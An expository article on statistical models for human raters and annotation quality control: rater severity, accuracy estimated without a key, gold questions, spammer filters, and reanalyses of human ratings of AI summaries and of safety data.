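These calculations require knowing which messages are threatening. Exam boards don't know an essay's true level, so they infer it from several raters' scores. DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson (2011) built a model that does this and gives each rater a sensitivity and a set of criteria. Park (2011) used the approach in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* to study raters whose scoring changes over time.

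DeCarlo and colleagues were extending the *hierarchical rater model*, which Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, developed for large school assessments. It has two levels. At the upper level, a student's proficiency determines an "ideal rating" for each answer. At the lower level, raters report that ideal rating with some bias and some noise. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, give the lower level as

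P(rating k) ∝ exp(−[k − (η + φ)]² / 2ψ²)

Here η is the ideal rating, φ is the rater's bias (negative for a harsh rater) and ψ is the rater's inconsistency.

Suppose the ideal rating is 3 on a four-point scale. A harsh but steady rater (φ = −1, ψ = 0.4) gives it a 2 about 92% of the time and a 3 only 4% of the time. An unbiased but noisy rater (φ = 0, ψ = 1.2) gives it a 3 about 38% of the time, with the other ratings spread across the scale. On such items, the noisy rater matches a correct key nine times as often. Yet the harsh rater's 2 is much more informative, because anyone who knows the bias can add a point. The correction fails only at the bottom of the scale, where this rater gives a 1 to work that deserves either a 1 or a 2.

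The hierarchical model also corrects a fault in the many-facet Rasch model, which treats five ratings of one essay as five separate pieces of evidence about the writer and so makes the results look more precise than they are. In simulations, Song and colleagues found that the hierarchical model consistently estimated proficiency better than a standard model without rater parameters. However, they generated the biased ratings from the hierarchical model itself, which gave it an advantage.

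The ideal rating is the rating expected on average across raters, assuming their biases cancel out, rather than the rating an ideal rater would give.

### Grading raters without a key

Some models estimate raters' accuracy with no gold answers at all. The formula for agreement between a rater and a key also works for two raters with independent errors. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ on yes/no questions, it rearranges to

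2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three raters provide three such equations, enough to find three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, one solution is that the raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The other is that they are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, which the analyst rules out by assuming that raters mostly do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene published a model in 1979 that applies this idea to any number of raters and categories. They developed it to reconcile patient histories taken by different doctors. The model estimates how common each category is and produces a table of error rates for each rater, showing how often the rater gives each answer for each true category. Dora and Emil have the same agreement score but would get different tables. Dora never raises a false alarm, so a flag from her is conclusive, while a flag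 from Emil is right three times in four.

A model that uses these tables can overturn a majority vote. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which two raters choose category 1 and a third, more accurate rater chooses category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1, and the model puts the probability that this item does at 11%. Passonneau and Carpenter also point out that a biased rater with low accuracy and low agreement can still supply a lot of information. But if too many raters systematically give wrong answers, the model can't separate "the truth from the lies".

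MACE, a 2013 model common in language research, reduces a rater's error table to a single competence figure, which makes it convenient for filtering out spammers. It assumes that on each item a rater either gives the true answer or "spams", meaning answers from a personal habit unrelated to the item. Competence is the share of items on which the rater doesn't spam. Dora's answers fit a rater who spams half the time and always says "no" when doing so, while Emil's fit one who spams half the time and guesses evenly. Both get a competence of 0.5, and only the estimate of their spamming habits tells them apart.

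*Cultural consensus theory*, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in anthropology in 1986, addresses a similar problem, in which a researcher studying a community's beliefs doesn't know in advance the answers or who knows them best. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, compare the task to working out a test's answer key while grading the people who took it. In the theory's model for continuous answers, each person perceives the consensus answer with some error, which is larger for difficult questions and smaller for competent people, and then shifts and stretches that perception when reporting it. The model treats severity as part of the shift, and measures competence by how closely a person's answers track the consensus after the shift and stretch are removed.

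All these methods infer competence from agreement with other people, so the conformity problem returns with the crowd in the requester's place. Suppose Femi is right on 90% of yes/no questions and makes independent errors. Gita and Hugo are each right on 70%, but they use the same faulty shortcut and agree with each other 95% of the time. Each of them agrees with Femi on 66% of questions. The three equations then give these results:

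| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Femi | 90% | 67% |
| Gita | 70% | 97% |
| Hugo | 70% | 97% |

With a fourth rater, the agreement rates may contradict one another, which would reveal that some errors are not independent, but not which raters were making them. As a real example of the cause, Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project that marked names in text, in which different annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

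Closeness to the consensus is a fair measure of knowledge when an anthropologist asks which foods a community considers healthy, because the consensus is the right answer to that question. It is a less certain measure when a requester asks whether a chatbot's medical advice is correct, because the consensus is then only evidence of the right answer.

### Different answers for different groups

NUTMEG is a version of MACE in which each group of raters can have its own correct answer to each item. In the model, a rater who isn't spamming gives their group's answer, so disagreement between groups no longer lowers anyone's estimated competence.

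Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested their model, NUTMEG, on simulated data with 150 raters, 500 yes/no items and five ratings per item. They split the raters into a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%. They varied the share of items on which the two groups truly disagreed from none to all, and average spamming from 0% to 25%. Across all runs, NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated 0.81 with raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As disagreement between the groups increased, MACE and the other single-answer methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority's answers and did nearly as well as the other methods on the majority's.

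The correlations were about the same for members of both groups, but MACE could still treat the groups unequally, because a model can rank people correctly within a group while scoring the whole group too low. Ivey and colleagues warn that a requester who uses a traditional model could mistake high-quality raters who systematically disagree for low-quality ones.

The simulation was favourable to NUTMEG because the simulated raters behaved as the model assumes, giving either their group's true answer or a random one, with no shared mistakes. In real data, community members who recognise gang-related objects that outsiders miss would appear as a consistent group, but so would raters who had all misread the same instruction, and NUTMEG would estimate a separate "truth" for each group.

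Estimating a small group's answers also takes many ratings per item. With five ratings per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items get no minority rating. In a second simulation, reaching 92% accuracy on a group's answers took five ratings per item when the group made up 30% of raters, and would have taken more than 15 if it had made up 10%. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when it was very rare and underestimated it when it was nearly total. On real data, it improved predictions of how groups judge politeness but not offensiveness.

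NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input, and requesters often choose demographic categories that may not match how raters actually disagree. *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* (Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by inferring groups from the ratings, and it also gives each rater a separate discrimination and threshold. But neither approach helps much when a skilled rater is the only dissenter. If Cleo is the only rater who sees that the stranger's question is a threat, no group shares her answer, and NUTMEG will treat it as spam.

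### What the data must contain

Separating severity from quality requires raters to share some items. If one team rates only system A and another rates only system B, a gap between their average ratings could mean that A is better or that its raters are more lenient, and no calculation can determine which. A chain of shared items has to connect every rater to every other, but not everyone has to rate everything.

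A few well-placed ratings can link the raters. Two raters scored each of the German essays, and one additional rater then scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles. In the technicians' examination, only one judge scored each piece of work, but Linacre and colleagues linked all the judges by dividing every candidate's 15 pieces among three judges and rotating the combinations. For AI output, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five ratings per item, with raters spread so that no group works on an isolated set. Estimating personal thresholds and error tables requires more data than estimating severity alone, because they involve more numbers for each rater.

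Gold questions could supply some of these links, since many raters answer the same ones. A requester who kept every raw answer, including those of people who failed, could fit a rater model to the quiz answers without relying on the answer key. Very easy questions would help little, because they don't reveal how strict each rater is.

Even when every rater scores every output, the model can only estimate each rater's severity relative to the other raters. Adding one logit to every output's quality and every rater's severity leaves the predicted ratings unchanged, so analysts have to fix the scale, usually by setting average severity to zero. If a company hires only lenient raters, the typical one will look neutral and a rater who applies the intended standard will look harsh.

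Eckes writes that raters can be judged against other raters or against an external standard, usually the agreed scores of a group of experts. The external standard anchors the scale, but it is another answer key and has all the same problems. Wu notes that experts also disagree with one another and that the choice of experts can be somewhat arbitrary.

The same limit applies to ability. Suppose a rater flags a type of message that everyone else considers harmless. A good model can show that the rater is consistent and isn't guessing, but the ratings would look the same whether the rater alone understood the messages or had misread the instructions. Only outside evidence, such as what the senders went on to do, can show which is true.

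### Finding wrong answers in the key

Test publishers routinely use raters' or students' answers to check the answer key. For each question, they compare the people who did best on the rest of the test with those who did worst. The best group should match the key more often, so a question where it matches less often is suspect. The difference between the two groups' rates of matching the key is the question's *discrimination index*.

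Comparing how the best and worst raters answer a gold question can catch errors that a simple miss rate hides. Suppose 200 raters take a quiz and 90% of them match the key on one question, but 14 of the 20 who missed it are among the 50 best raters and only one is among the 50 worst. The best group matches the key 72% of the time and the worst group 98%, so the discrimination index, which is the best group's rate minus the worst group's, is −0.26. This gives the requester reason to recheck the question, because the key may be wrong or the question may have a second defensible answer that only careful readers notice.

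The calculation should include everyone who took the quiz. After screening, the worst group is gone and there is little left to compare.

Item analysis works only if the highest-scoring raters are the best raters. This requires the rest of the key to be mostly correct and its errors not to follow a pattern that some raters share. Suppose the key is right on 85% of questions, half the raters are always right, and the other half are the copiers from the earlier calculations, who give the key's answer 95% of the time. The copiers score 95% and the accurate raters score 85%, so the analysis treats the copiers as the best group.

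| | Copiers who match the key | Always-correct raters who match the key | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a wrong key | 95% | 0% | +0.95 |
| Questions with a right key | 95% | 100% | −0.05 |

The questions with wrong answers in the key now have high values, while the correctly keyed ones have slightly negative values. A requester who removed the questions with negative values would keep exactly the wrongly keyed ones. The requester can avoid this by using some other measure to identify the best raters, such as their results on questions that a different person wrote and keyed.

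## Rating data reanalysed with these models

Researchers have fitted rater models to several sets of real ratings of AI output and online text. The results indicate how much working raters differ in severity and how much disagreement remains after adjusting for severity.

### Fifteen raters of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried their version of the many-facet Rasch model on ratings that OpenAI had published. OpenAI had trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries as feedback, and then tested them on news articles. Fifteen raters scored the news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings cover 639 articles and 19 sources of summaries, including human-written reference summaries, the first three sentences of each article, and models trained in various ways.

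At least two raters scored 371 of the summaries. On these, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measured agreement with *weighted kappa*, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence.

These figures are low partly because most raters gave many 7s. Pairs of raters gave the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but two people who each gave 7s at random to 80% of summaries would both give a 7 to 64% of them, and kappa corrects for such chance agreement. Even the uncorrected 68.5% would be too low to pass many screens. If one rater's accuracy scores had been the answer key and the pass mark had been 70%, a typical colleague would have narrowly failed. Exact agreement on coverage and overall quality was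 much lower.

Most raters had severity estimates near the average. Raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and Raters 4, 10 and 12 were mostly severe. Rater 10 stood out for also favouring the middle of the scale for many of the sources, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend a closer look at this rater. They also suggest that projects could flag the most extreme 5% of raters on each measure for further training.

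A closer look at Rater 10 could show that this rater noticed either less than the others or more, because the severity and centrality estimates can't distinguish the two. The three severe raters were also the ones whose scores did not cluster at 7. When nearly every summary gets top marks, a rater who notices real flaws will look severe and may also look central. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish acknowledge that the many 7s may reflect good summaries or raters who could not tell the score levels apart. Wu's warning about retraining the best rater therefore applies here too.

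### A changed ranking

Adjusting for rater severity and centrality changed which models ranked highest. On average raw scores, T5, a large model trained on news summaries, ranked first, followed by a smaller model trained on news summaries and then the larger of OpenAI's main human-feedback models. After the adjustment, the larger human-feedback model and a smaller one ranked above all the other models and the human-written references. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages can lead a developer to choose the wrong system.

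Rater severity alone probably doesn't explain the change. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally harsh throughout would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount and left the order much the same. Part of the change came from moving to a logit scale, which stretches differences near the top of the range. A statistical model with no rater parameters had already moved the larger human-feedback model from third place to second. A small shift was enough for this because the two were close, and OpenAI had described the larger model as almost as good as the one it overtook.

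The analysts could not get a single model covering all 19 sources to work, so they fitted one for each source. Because each model has its own zero point, comparing sources requires an assumption, such as that average rater severity was the same for every source. Separate fitting also makes it harder to distinguish severity from a real difference of opinion about one source. If Rater 10 thought the human-feedback summaries in particular were worse than other people did, a model fitted only to those summaries would treat that opinion as severity and correct for it. The estimates for the larger human-feedback model did rest on severe and central ratings, including Rater 10's, so its rise may reflect the removal of either a bias or a dissenting judgment.

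The estimates are also noisy, so a changed ranking needs to be tested against chance. Many summaries had only one rater, and some of the severity and centrality figures rest on small samples. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ranked AI essay graders by their agreement with human scores, then checked whether adjusting for severity reversed the order of any pair. The largest reversal was 0.029, but it needed to exceed 0.107 to be distinguishable from chance. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their analysis a proof of concept. Their analysis gives good evidence that the raters differed in severity, but much weaker evidence that the adjusted ranking is the right one.

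### Whether these raters had passed a screen

The fifteen raters had probably passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the paper on the project, reports that OpenAI kept only labelers who met a minimum standard for speed and for agreement with those researchers. The published ratings identify the raters only by number, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that each one met the standard. If they all did, they still differed widely in severity after the screening.

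However, the screen could hardly have removed severe raters, because it tested choices between two summaries. If a lenient rater would score two summaries 7 and 6, and a severe rater would score them 5 and 4, both prefer the first summary and so match the key. Dora, who perceives seriousness perfectly but flags too little, would get every such comparison right. For the 1-to-7 ratings, OpenAI describes a lighter process, in which researchers scored some summaries themselves, wrote instructions, ran a small trial and answered questions, and it mentions no pass mark. A pass mark based on exact scores would have counted both of the severe rater's scores as misses.

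OpenAI had already run into this problem in the earlier project described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). It first asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10, but found it difficult to judge their performance. Two good labelers often differed by "a (noisy) monotonic transform", meaning one's scores were roughly a shifted or stretched version of the other's, in the same order. Scores also drifted as labelers got used to the model's changing output. OpenAI thus regarded some labelers as good even though their scores regularly differed.

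A requester who needs only the order of items can therefore screen raters on comparisons and avoid rejecting people for severity. Raters who share the requester's tastes or mistakes would still have an advantage. Comparisons also can't show where a rater draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable, which is often what a requester needs to know about safety.

### Ordering and discriminating

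In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) studied how much raters' scores respond to the seriousness of a safety violation. Their method compares each rater's scores, from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), with a yes/no reference in two ways. It does not place all raters on one shared scale of seriousness, as a Rasch model does.

*Discriminating* means giving violations higher scores than harmless items. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores strictly higher than a randomly chosen harmless item.

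*Ordering* means that each step up the scale indicates a more serious item. For each score, the analyst calculates the share of items that are violations according to the reference. The measure is higher when this share rises from one score to the next and lower when it falls. Like the discrimination measure, it runs from 0 to 1.

Three invented raters show the difference. Each scores 200 images, half of which the reference counts as violations.

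| Rater | Share of violations at scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Ordering | Discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the whole scale | 0%, 29%, 50%, 71%, 100% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Reluctant to give high scores | 0%, 35%, 62%, 88%, 100% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Spots violations but scores them at random | 9%, 82%, 82%, 82%, 82% | 0.49 | 0.81 |

The reluctant rater sees what the first rater sees, but gives a score one point lower to half of the images that the first rater scored 2 or more. The two give the same score to 71% of the images, which would barely pass a typical screen, yet the reluctant rater's scores rank the images just as well as the first rater's. The third rater separates violations from harmless images fairly well, but a 4 from this rater is no more worrying than a 1.

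Mishra and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with 30 raters and 1,000 items. When the simulated raters lowered a proportion of their higher scores, ordering hardly changed, but discrimination fell substantially. Standard measures such as rank correlation also fell, so a requester relying on them would have thought less of raters who still ordered the items well.

The real ratings contained no clear example of such raters. The main dataset consisted of AI-generated images, which crowd raters from 30 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender had rated using their own judgment. Expert raters had marked the same images safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Measured against the experts' labels, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the weakest ordering but discriminated about as well as the rest. For sexual images, the ordering score was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45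 for White raters, while their discrimination scores were 0.62 and 0.64.

Mishra and colleagues then compared the same ratings with the judgment of the rest of the crowd instead of the experts' verdicts. The groups of Black raters now scored lowest on both measures, which they had not done against the guidelines. On images that might be biased, Black and Latinx raters had been the ethnic groups most responsive to the guidelines' standard. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective view may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, while the guidelines seem to cover them. This is plausible, though the ratings alone can't confirm it. A requester who built a key from the crowd's majority view would probably have rated these groups' work lower than one who used the guidelines.

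Agreement with the crowd sometimes seems to reflect knowledge. In a second dataset, of 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity, groups of raters aged 18 to 24 were the most responsive to how serious the rest of the crowd judged a comment to be. Mishra and colleagues connect this to the fact that people of that age were the most active on the websites the comments came from, and so may have known the slang and styles of attack.

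These results are for groups. For the images, each group's score was the one its members gave most often, so the results don't show how any single rater would perform. The ordering measure also partly measures habit, because using the whole scale raises the result. Under the published code, a rater who used only 0 and 4 and never made a mistake would score 1.0 for discriminating but 0.17 for ordering. Weak ordering may therefore mean that a group perceives seriousness differently, or just that it avoids some of the scores.

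Mishra and colleagues say they did not design the measures to exclude groups that respond less to a chosen reference. They recommend selecting the most responsive raters from every group. This would keep all the groups represented but would still favour the people in each group who are closest to the reference.

### What remains after severity

Severity explains only some of a rater's departures from the key. The rest is *misfit*, which fit statistics detect. Suppose the key gives a summary a 4, and two raters both give it a 3. The model expects 2.8 from the first rater, who is harsh, and 4.6 from the second, who is lenient. Severity therefore explains the first rater's departure from the key but not the second's.

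*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured these leftover differences in SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers had scored them from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Even after adjustment with a many-facet Rasch model, human ratings differed from their expected values by a root mean square of about 0.9 points. That is large on a five-point scale, so correcting for severity would leave much of the disagreement in place.

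The leftover differences were largest where the raters disagreed most with one another. Cong and colleagues treat this only as a check that their measure works, and caution that a large difference may come from disagreement over the item, a poorly fitting model or something the model leaves out. By their measure, 57% of human coherence judgments were hard to predict, compared with 43% of relevance judgments. A good rater would therefore be more likely to miss a gold question about coherence than one about relevance.

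The same study shows that correcting for severity doesn't make all raters interchangeable. Cong and colleagues compared the quality estimates from human ratings with those from seven of the larger AI judges. The rank correlation was 0.41 with all eight human raters and 0.69 with only the three experts. Severity can't explain the gap, because the model had already adjusted for it. The crowdworkers may have been noisier than the experts, which would count against their ability. But the gap could also arise without any lack of ability, if the crowdworkers attended to different qualities or if the AI judges share the experts' habits.

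In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) reanalysed the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, in which 11,143 people each rated a subset of 50,070 social media comments by answering ten questions per comment. Their model includes a severity term for each rater, though here a "severe" rater is one who is reluctant to call a comment hateful. They follow the Rasch tradition of treating poor fit as information about the question, the rater or the concept, so a badly fitting answer does not automatically count against the person who gave it.

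One of the ten questions asked how far raters agreed that a comment called for the deliberate killing of a large group of people. It originally had five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The corpus's creators found that the five steps did not work properly for human raters, so they merged them into two. A gold question that accepted "strongly disagree" but not "disagree" would have failed raters over a distinction that the scale could not support.

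Agreement among people also varied widely from question to question. Sachdeva and Boudol measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For 70 comments that each had more than 200 raters, agreement was 0.81 on whether the comment was respectful and 0.54 on whether it presented a group as inferior. One comment told an immigrant in profane terms to learn the language, and 65% of people considered it dehumanising. About a third of raters would fail that question if the gold answer were "yes", and about two thirds if it were "no".

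Even severity may not be constant for each rater. Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier research on hate speech ratings, which found that raters judge comments differently when the target is a group they identify with. A model with one severity figure per rater would count this difference as misfit, although it could come from closer knowledge of the insult.

Large differences in severity are not inevitable. In the English school essays that Sunkavalli used for comparison, two trained raters differed by only about 1% of the score range on average, though some individual differences would have cancelled out if many people filled those two roles. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also cite research in which large rater effects were uncommon among the big pools of experienced raters at testing companies. They expect more trouble in AI projects, where pools are often smaller and less well trained, so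 a few unusual raters can affect the results. Training doesn't always remove the problem, since the 18 trained raters of German essays still differed widely in severity.

### The missing raters

The summarization ratings include none from people who failed the agreement test. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired about 80 contractors for the project, and the published news ratings cover fifteen raters. In the earlier project, OpenAI discarded data from workers it considered low-quality and did not use the answers to its quality-control questions in its experiments.

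No rater model can determine from the ratings of people who passed the screen whether those who failed were careless or skilled. If 40 people apply to rate summaries and 25 fail, all 25 may have been careless, or ten of them may have been skilled raters who disagreed with the gold answers. The remaining 15 could produce the same ratings in both cases, and so the same estimates of severity, centrality and fit.

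The missing raters also affect how the remaining ones look. Severity estimates are relative, so Rater 10, an outlier among the fifteen people who passed the screen, might have been ordinary among all the applicants. If the screen removed people who read the instructions in another reasonable way, agreement among the fifteen may also make the task look more clear-cut than it is.

Published ratings seldom allow analysis with a rater model, even for people who passed the screening. Cong and colleagues found very few public collections of summary ratings that include several ratings per item and distinguish the raters. Saved quiz answers from people who failed would show only that they disagreed with the key, not how well they would have done the job. To find that out, a researcher has to let everyone do the work and apply the pass mark afterwards.

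## Experiments on gold questions and rater filters

Researchers seldom keep the work of people who fail a quality check. To test rater filters on known spammers, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, needed datasets that still contained the spammers' answers. They considered 22 datasets and could use two. Other teams told them that the data no longer existed, and the survey of malicious workers by Gadiraju and colleagues had also disappeared.

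### Filters that compare raters with one another

The first dataset, DICES-350, contains judgments from 123 people, who each rated the same 350 items of possibly harmful language on a three-point scale. The dataset's creators had classed 19 of the people as spammers. In the second dataset, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork on a seven-point scale. Everyone in each dataset had answered every question, so Fleisig and colleagues could apply a filter afterwards and see whom it removed.

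They tested three filters, each of which ranks raters so that the requester can drop the lowest. One used the competence scores from MACE. The *kappa filter* calculates chance-corrected agreement between a rater and each colleague in turn, then averages the results. *CrowdTruth* multiplies two scores:

rater quality = agreement with the group's answers × agreement with individual colleagues

For the first score, suppose ten colleagues judge a message, and seven choose "harmless", one "unsure" and two "harmful". CrowdTruth treats these totals as a vector and calculates its cosine similarity to the rater's own answer. A rater who chose "harmless" scores 0.95, and one who chose "harmful" scores 0.27. If the colleagues had split 5–1–4, the scores would be 0.77 and 0.62, so disagreeing with the majority lowers a rater's score less on a divided item. Divided items also carry less weight in the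 average.

The second score gives more weight to agreement with colleagues whose own quality scores are high. Since each person's score depends on everyone else's, the software repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. This weighting could compound a minority's disadvantage, because once its members have low scores, agreeing with one another does little to raise those scores.

None of the filters was good at picking out spammers. Removing nobody from DICES-350 classifies 104 of the 123 raters correctly. Each spammer removed adds one correct classification and each genuine rater removed subtracts one, so a filter beats removing nobody only while more than half of the people it removes are spammers. On the crowdwork survey, no filter beat removing nobody at any cut-off. On DICES-350, MACE and the kappa filter did so until they had removed nearly 10% of raters, and performed best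 at 2% to 4%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

This is a demanding standard. If 40% of the people a filter removes from the survey are spammers, it does twice as well as random removal, and a requester who worries more about spam than about losing good raters might accept that. But Fleisig and colleagues also found that the survey's average answers stayed close to those of the genuine raters only while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, about ten. The filters also tended to reduce the variety of answers, and CrowdTruth reduced it most, even though its designers had tried to allow for ambiguous items. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that the filters often remove people who disagree instead of spammers.

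### Spammers who always give the same answer

Most of the real spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. The few who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout.

A filter based on agreement can easily miss raters who answer without reading. Suppose that on every item 70% of genuine raters say "harmless" and 30% say "harmful". Someone who always clicks "harmless" will match a randomly chosen genuine rater 70% of the time, while a genuine rater who finds half of the items harmful will match another only 50% of the time.

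Fleisig and colleagues confirmed the weakness by adding simulated spammers. All three filters did well against spammers who answered at random. When spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, CrowdTruth and the kappa filter did no better than removing nobody. MACE caught all of these spammers on DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers seemed highly competent.

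The finding about real spammers may partly reflect how the datasets' creators identified them. The creators used answering patterns, attention checks and other records, and a person who clicks the same button 350 times is easy to spot. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that some spammer labels may be wrong.

### From the crowd to the key

These filters measure agreement with other raters, whereas gold questions measure agreement with a requester's key. The result carries over only in part.

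Gold questions should work better against repetitive spammers if the key's answers are balanced. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding unambiguous test questions and recording data such as the time a person spends on the task.

Gold questions can also screen out dissenters when the answers are contested. If the answer key comes from a majority vote, or from a requester who shares the majority view, a pass mark will exclude largely the same raters as the kappa filter. If the requester holds a minority view, it will exclude raters who agree with the majority. A quiz of clear-cut questions would have little effect on either group.

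The study also does not show how many of the dissenters the filters wrongly removed had good judgment. The survey asked for personal opinions, so every honest answer was correct, and DICES-350 contains no independent measure of ability.

The 5% figure is also a poor general rule. Spammers made up 15% and 19% of these two groups, so a 5% cut would have left most of them in. It would leave in far more on an open platform like the one Gadiraju and colleagues studied, where 43% of workers failed an attention check. The figure reflects how few raters these filters could confidently identify as spammers.

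### Gold questions with feedback

The best experimental evidence for gold questions comes from *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, a study at Amazon by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match scored 100% and a missed face scored zero.

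With *visible gold*, a worker who finished a gold image immediately saw the correct boxes beside their own, with a count of missed faces and stray boxes. Hettiachchi and colleagues compared this with other common ways to improve quality:

| Method | Average box accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task, no gold questions | 73.7% |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5% |
| Small jobs of up to three faces, which other workers had marked | 71.7% |
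| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1% |
| Small jobs of up to three faces, marked from the answer key | 67.5% |
| Low base pay with a bonus for each correct box | 59.5% |
| Several workers in turn, each adding to the last one's boxes | 55.6% |

Visible gold was the only method that improved on the ordinary task. A later version, which reached 79.3%, tested workers often at first and less often later, showed them their running score and quality tier, paid bonuses, and blocked anyone who failed three gold images in a row and had a low average.

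The workers came from a pool of over 8,000 who had already qualified for this kind of task, so the gain came on top of an earlier screen. In the first round, Hettiachchi and colleagues blocked nobody for low scores on the gold images, so the 1.8-point gain did not come from expelling workers. Some of it may have come from workers leaving by choice, since many quit after a few images once they encountered the checks. Hettiachchi and colleagues see this as a good sign that the checks worked, and it may be, but their data do not show whether the workers who left were careless or just disliked being tested.

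### Does feedback teach the task or the requester's taste?

Feedback could raise scores by making people try harder, by teaching them the task, or by teaching them the habits of whoever wrote the key. The face experiment offers some evidence for effort. When workers saw all the gold images at the start, their accuracy declined over time, as it did without any gold. When gold images appeared throughout, accuracy held steady. Workers are unlikely to forget where to draw a box within an afternoon, but the motivation they get from a test could fade that quickly. Most of the gains from continued gold images also came on photographs with many faces, where workers are most tempted to stop early.

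The experiment can't rule out that workers also learned the key's conventions, because the gold answers and the answers used for the final scores came from the same collection. Suppose a worker draws boxes 10 units wide and 12 high around the face alone, while the key's boxes include the hair and are 15 high. The worker's boxes score 80%, however carefully drawn. Seeing the correct box once would be enough for the worker to fix this, and the gain of 20 points would be over three times the later version's improvement. Learning the convention is useful to a requester who wants uniform boxes, but it doesn't make the worker better at seeing faces. Hettiachchi and colleagues excluded statues and cartoon characters, where people might disagree about what counts as a face, and they leave open how visible gold would work with an imperfect key.

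An earlier experiment shows that gold questions can shift raters' answers even when the key is right. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, asked workers whether products matched a shopper's search. For example, a phone case is "not matching" for the search "iphone", which should return the phone. They randomly assigned 255 workers to five groups that had the same instructions, pay and test items and differed only in their mix of gold questions. Each worker had to pass 20 gold questions at the start and then got more during the work, with an explanation after every mistake.

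About 83% of the test items were "not matching". Workers who had seen few such items in training were less likely to recognise them:

| "Not matching" share of gold questions | Share of "not matching" test items that workers caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 70% | 69% |
| 23% | 71% | 71% |
| 47% | 77% | 75% |
| 56% | 80% | 76% |
| 84% | 83% | 79% |

Le and colleagues explain that workers learn how common each answer is and apply that expectation to later questions. In rater-model terms, the gold questions shifted the workers' criterion. Individual accuracy was highest when the training mix resembled the test items, partly because always answering "not matching" would have been right 83% of the time. The majority vote was most accurate, at 88%, when the training answers were most evenly spread, compared with 85% when they resembled the test items. This supports Appen's advice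 to balance the answers.

The mix could also have selected different people. Of the 149 workers who completed the training, 33 failed it. In a hypothetical example with two quizzes and only the two main categories, one rater gets 95% of matching items and 70% of non-matching items right, and another gets 70% of matching items and 95% of non-matching items right.

| Quiz | Rater who leans towards "matching" | Rater who leans towards "not matching" |
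|---|---|---|
| 80% matching items | 90% | 75% |
| 20% matching items | 75% | 90% |

With a pass mark of 80%, each quiz admits one rater and rejects the other, even though the two are equally accurate on a balanced quiz and the answer key has no errors. The workers who remained in the five groups may therefore have differed both in what they had learned and in which answers they tended to give from the start.

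### Paying for agreement

Requesters can also reward raters for anticipating what other people will answer. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social and financial incentives for workers analysing online content. Workers were more accurate when they had to think ahead about their peers' responses and money was at stake. Most of the other incentives had weak effects.

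This suggests that paying attention to other people's answers doesn't always damage judgment. A person who asks what most readers would conclude may read more carefully and drop an eccentric interpretation. But the benefit depends on the peers being mostly right. Suppose Cleo is certain that the stranger's question in the threat quiz is menacing, but expects eight in ten colleagues to miss it. If her bonus depends on matching a randomly chosen colleague, she can expect to earn it 20% of the time with the honest answer and 80% with the wrong one. A pass mark creates the same incentive whenever a rater can guess what the requester thinks.

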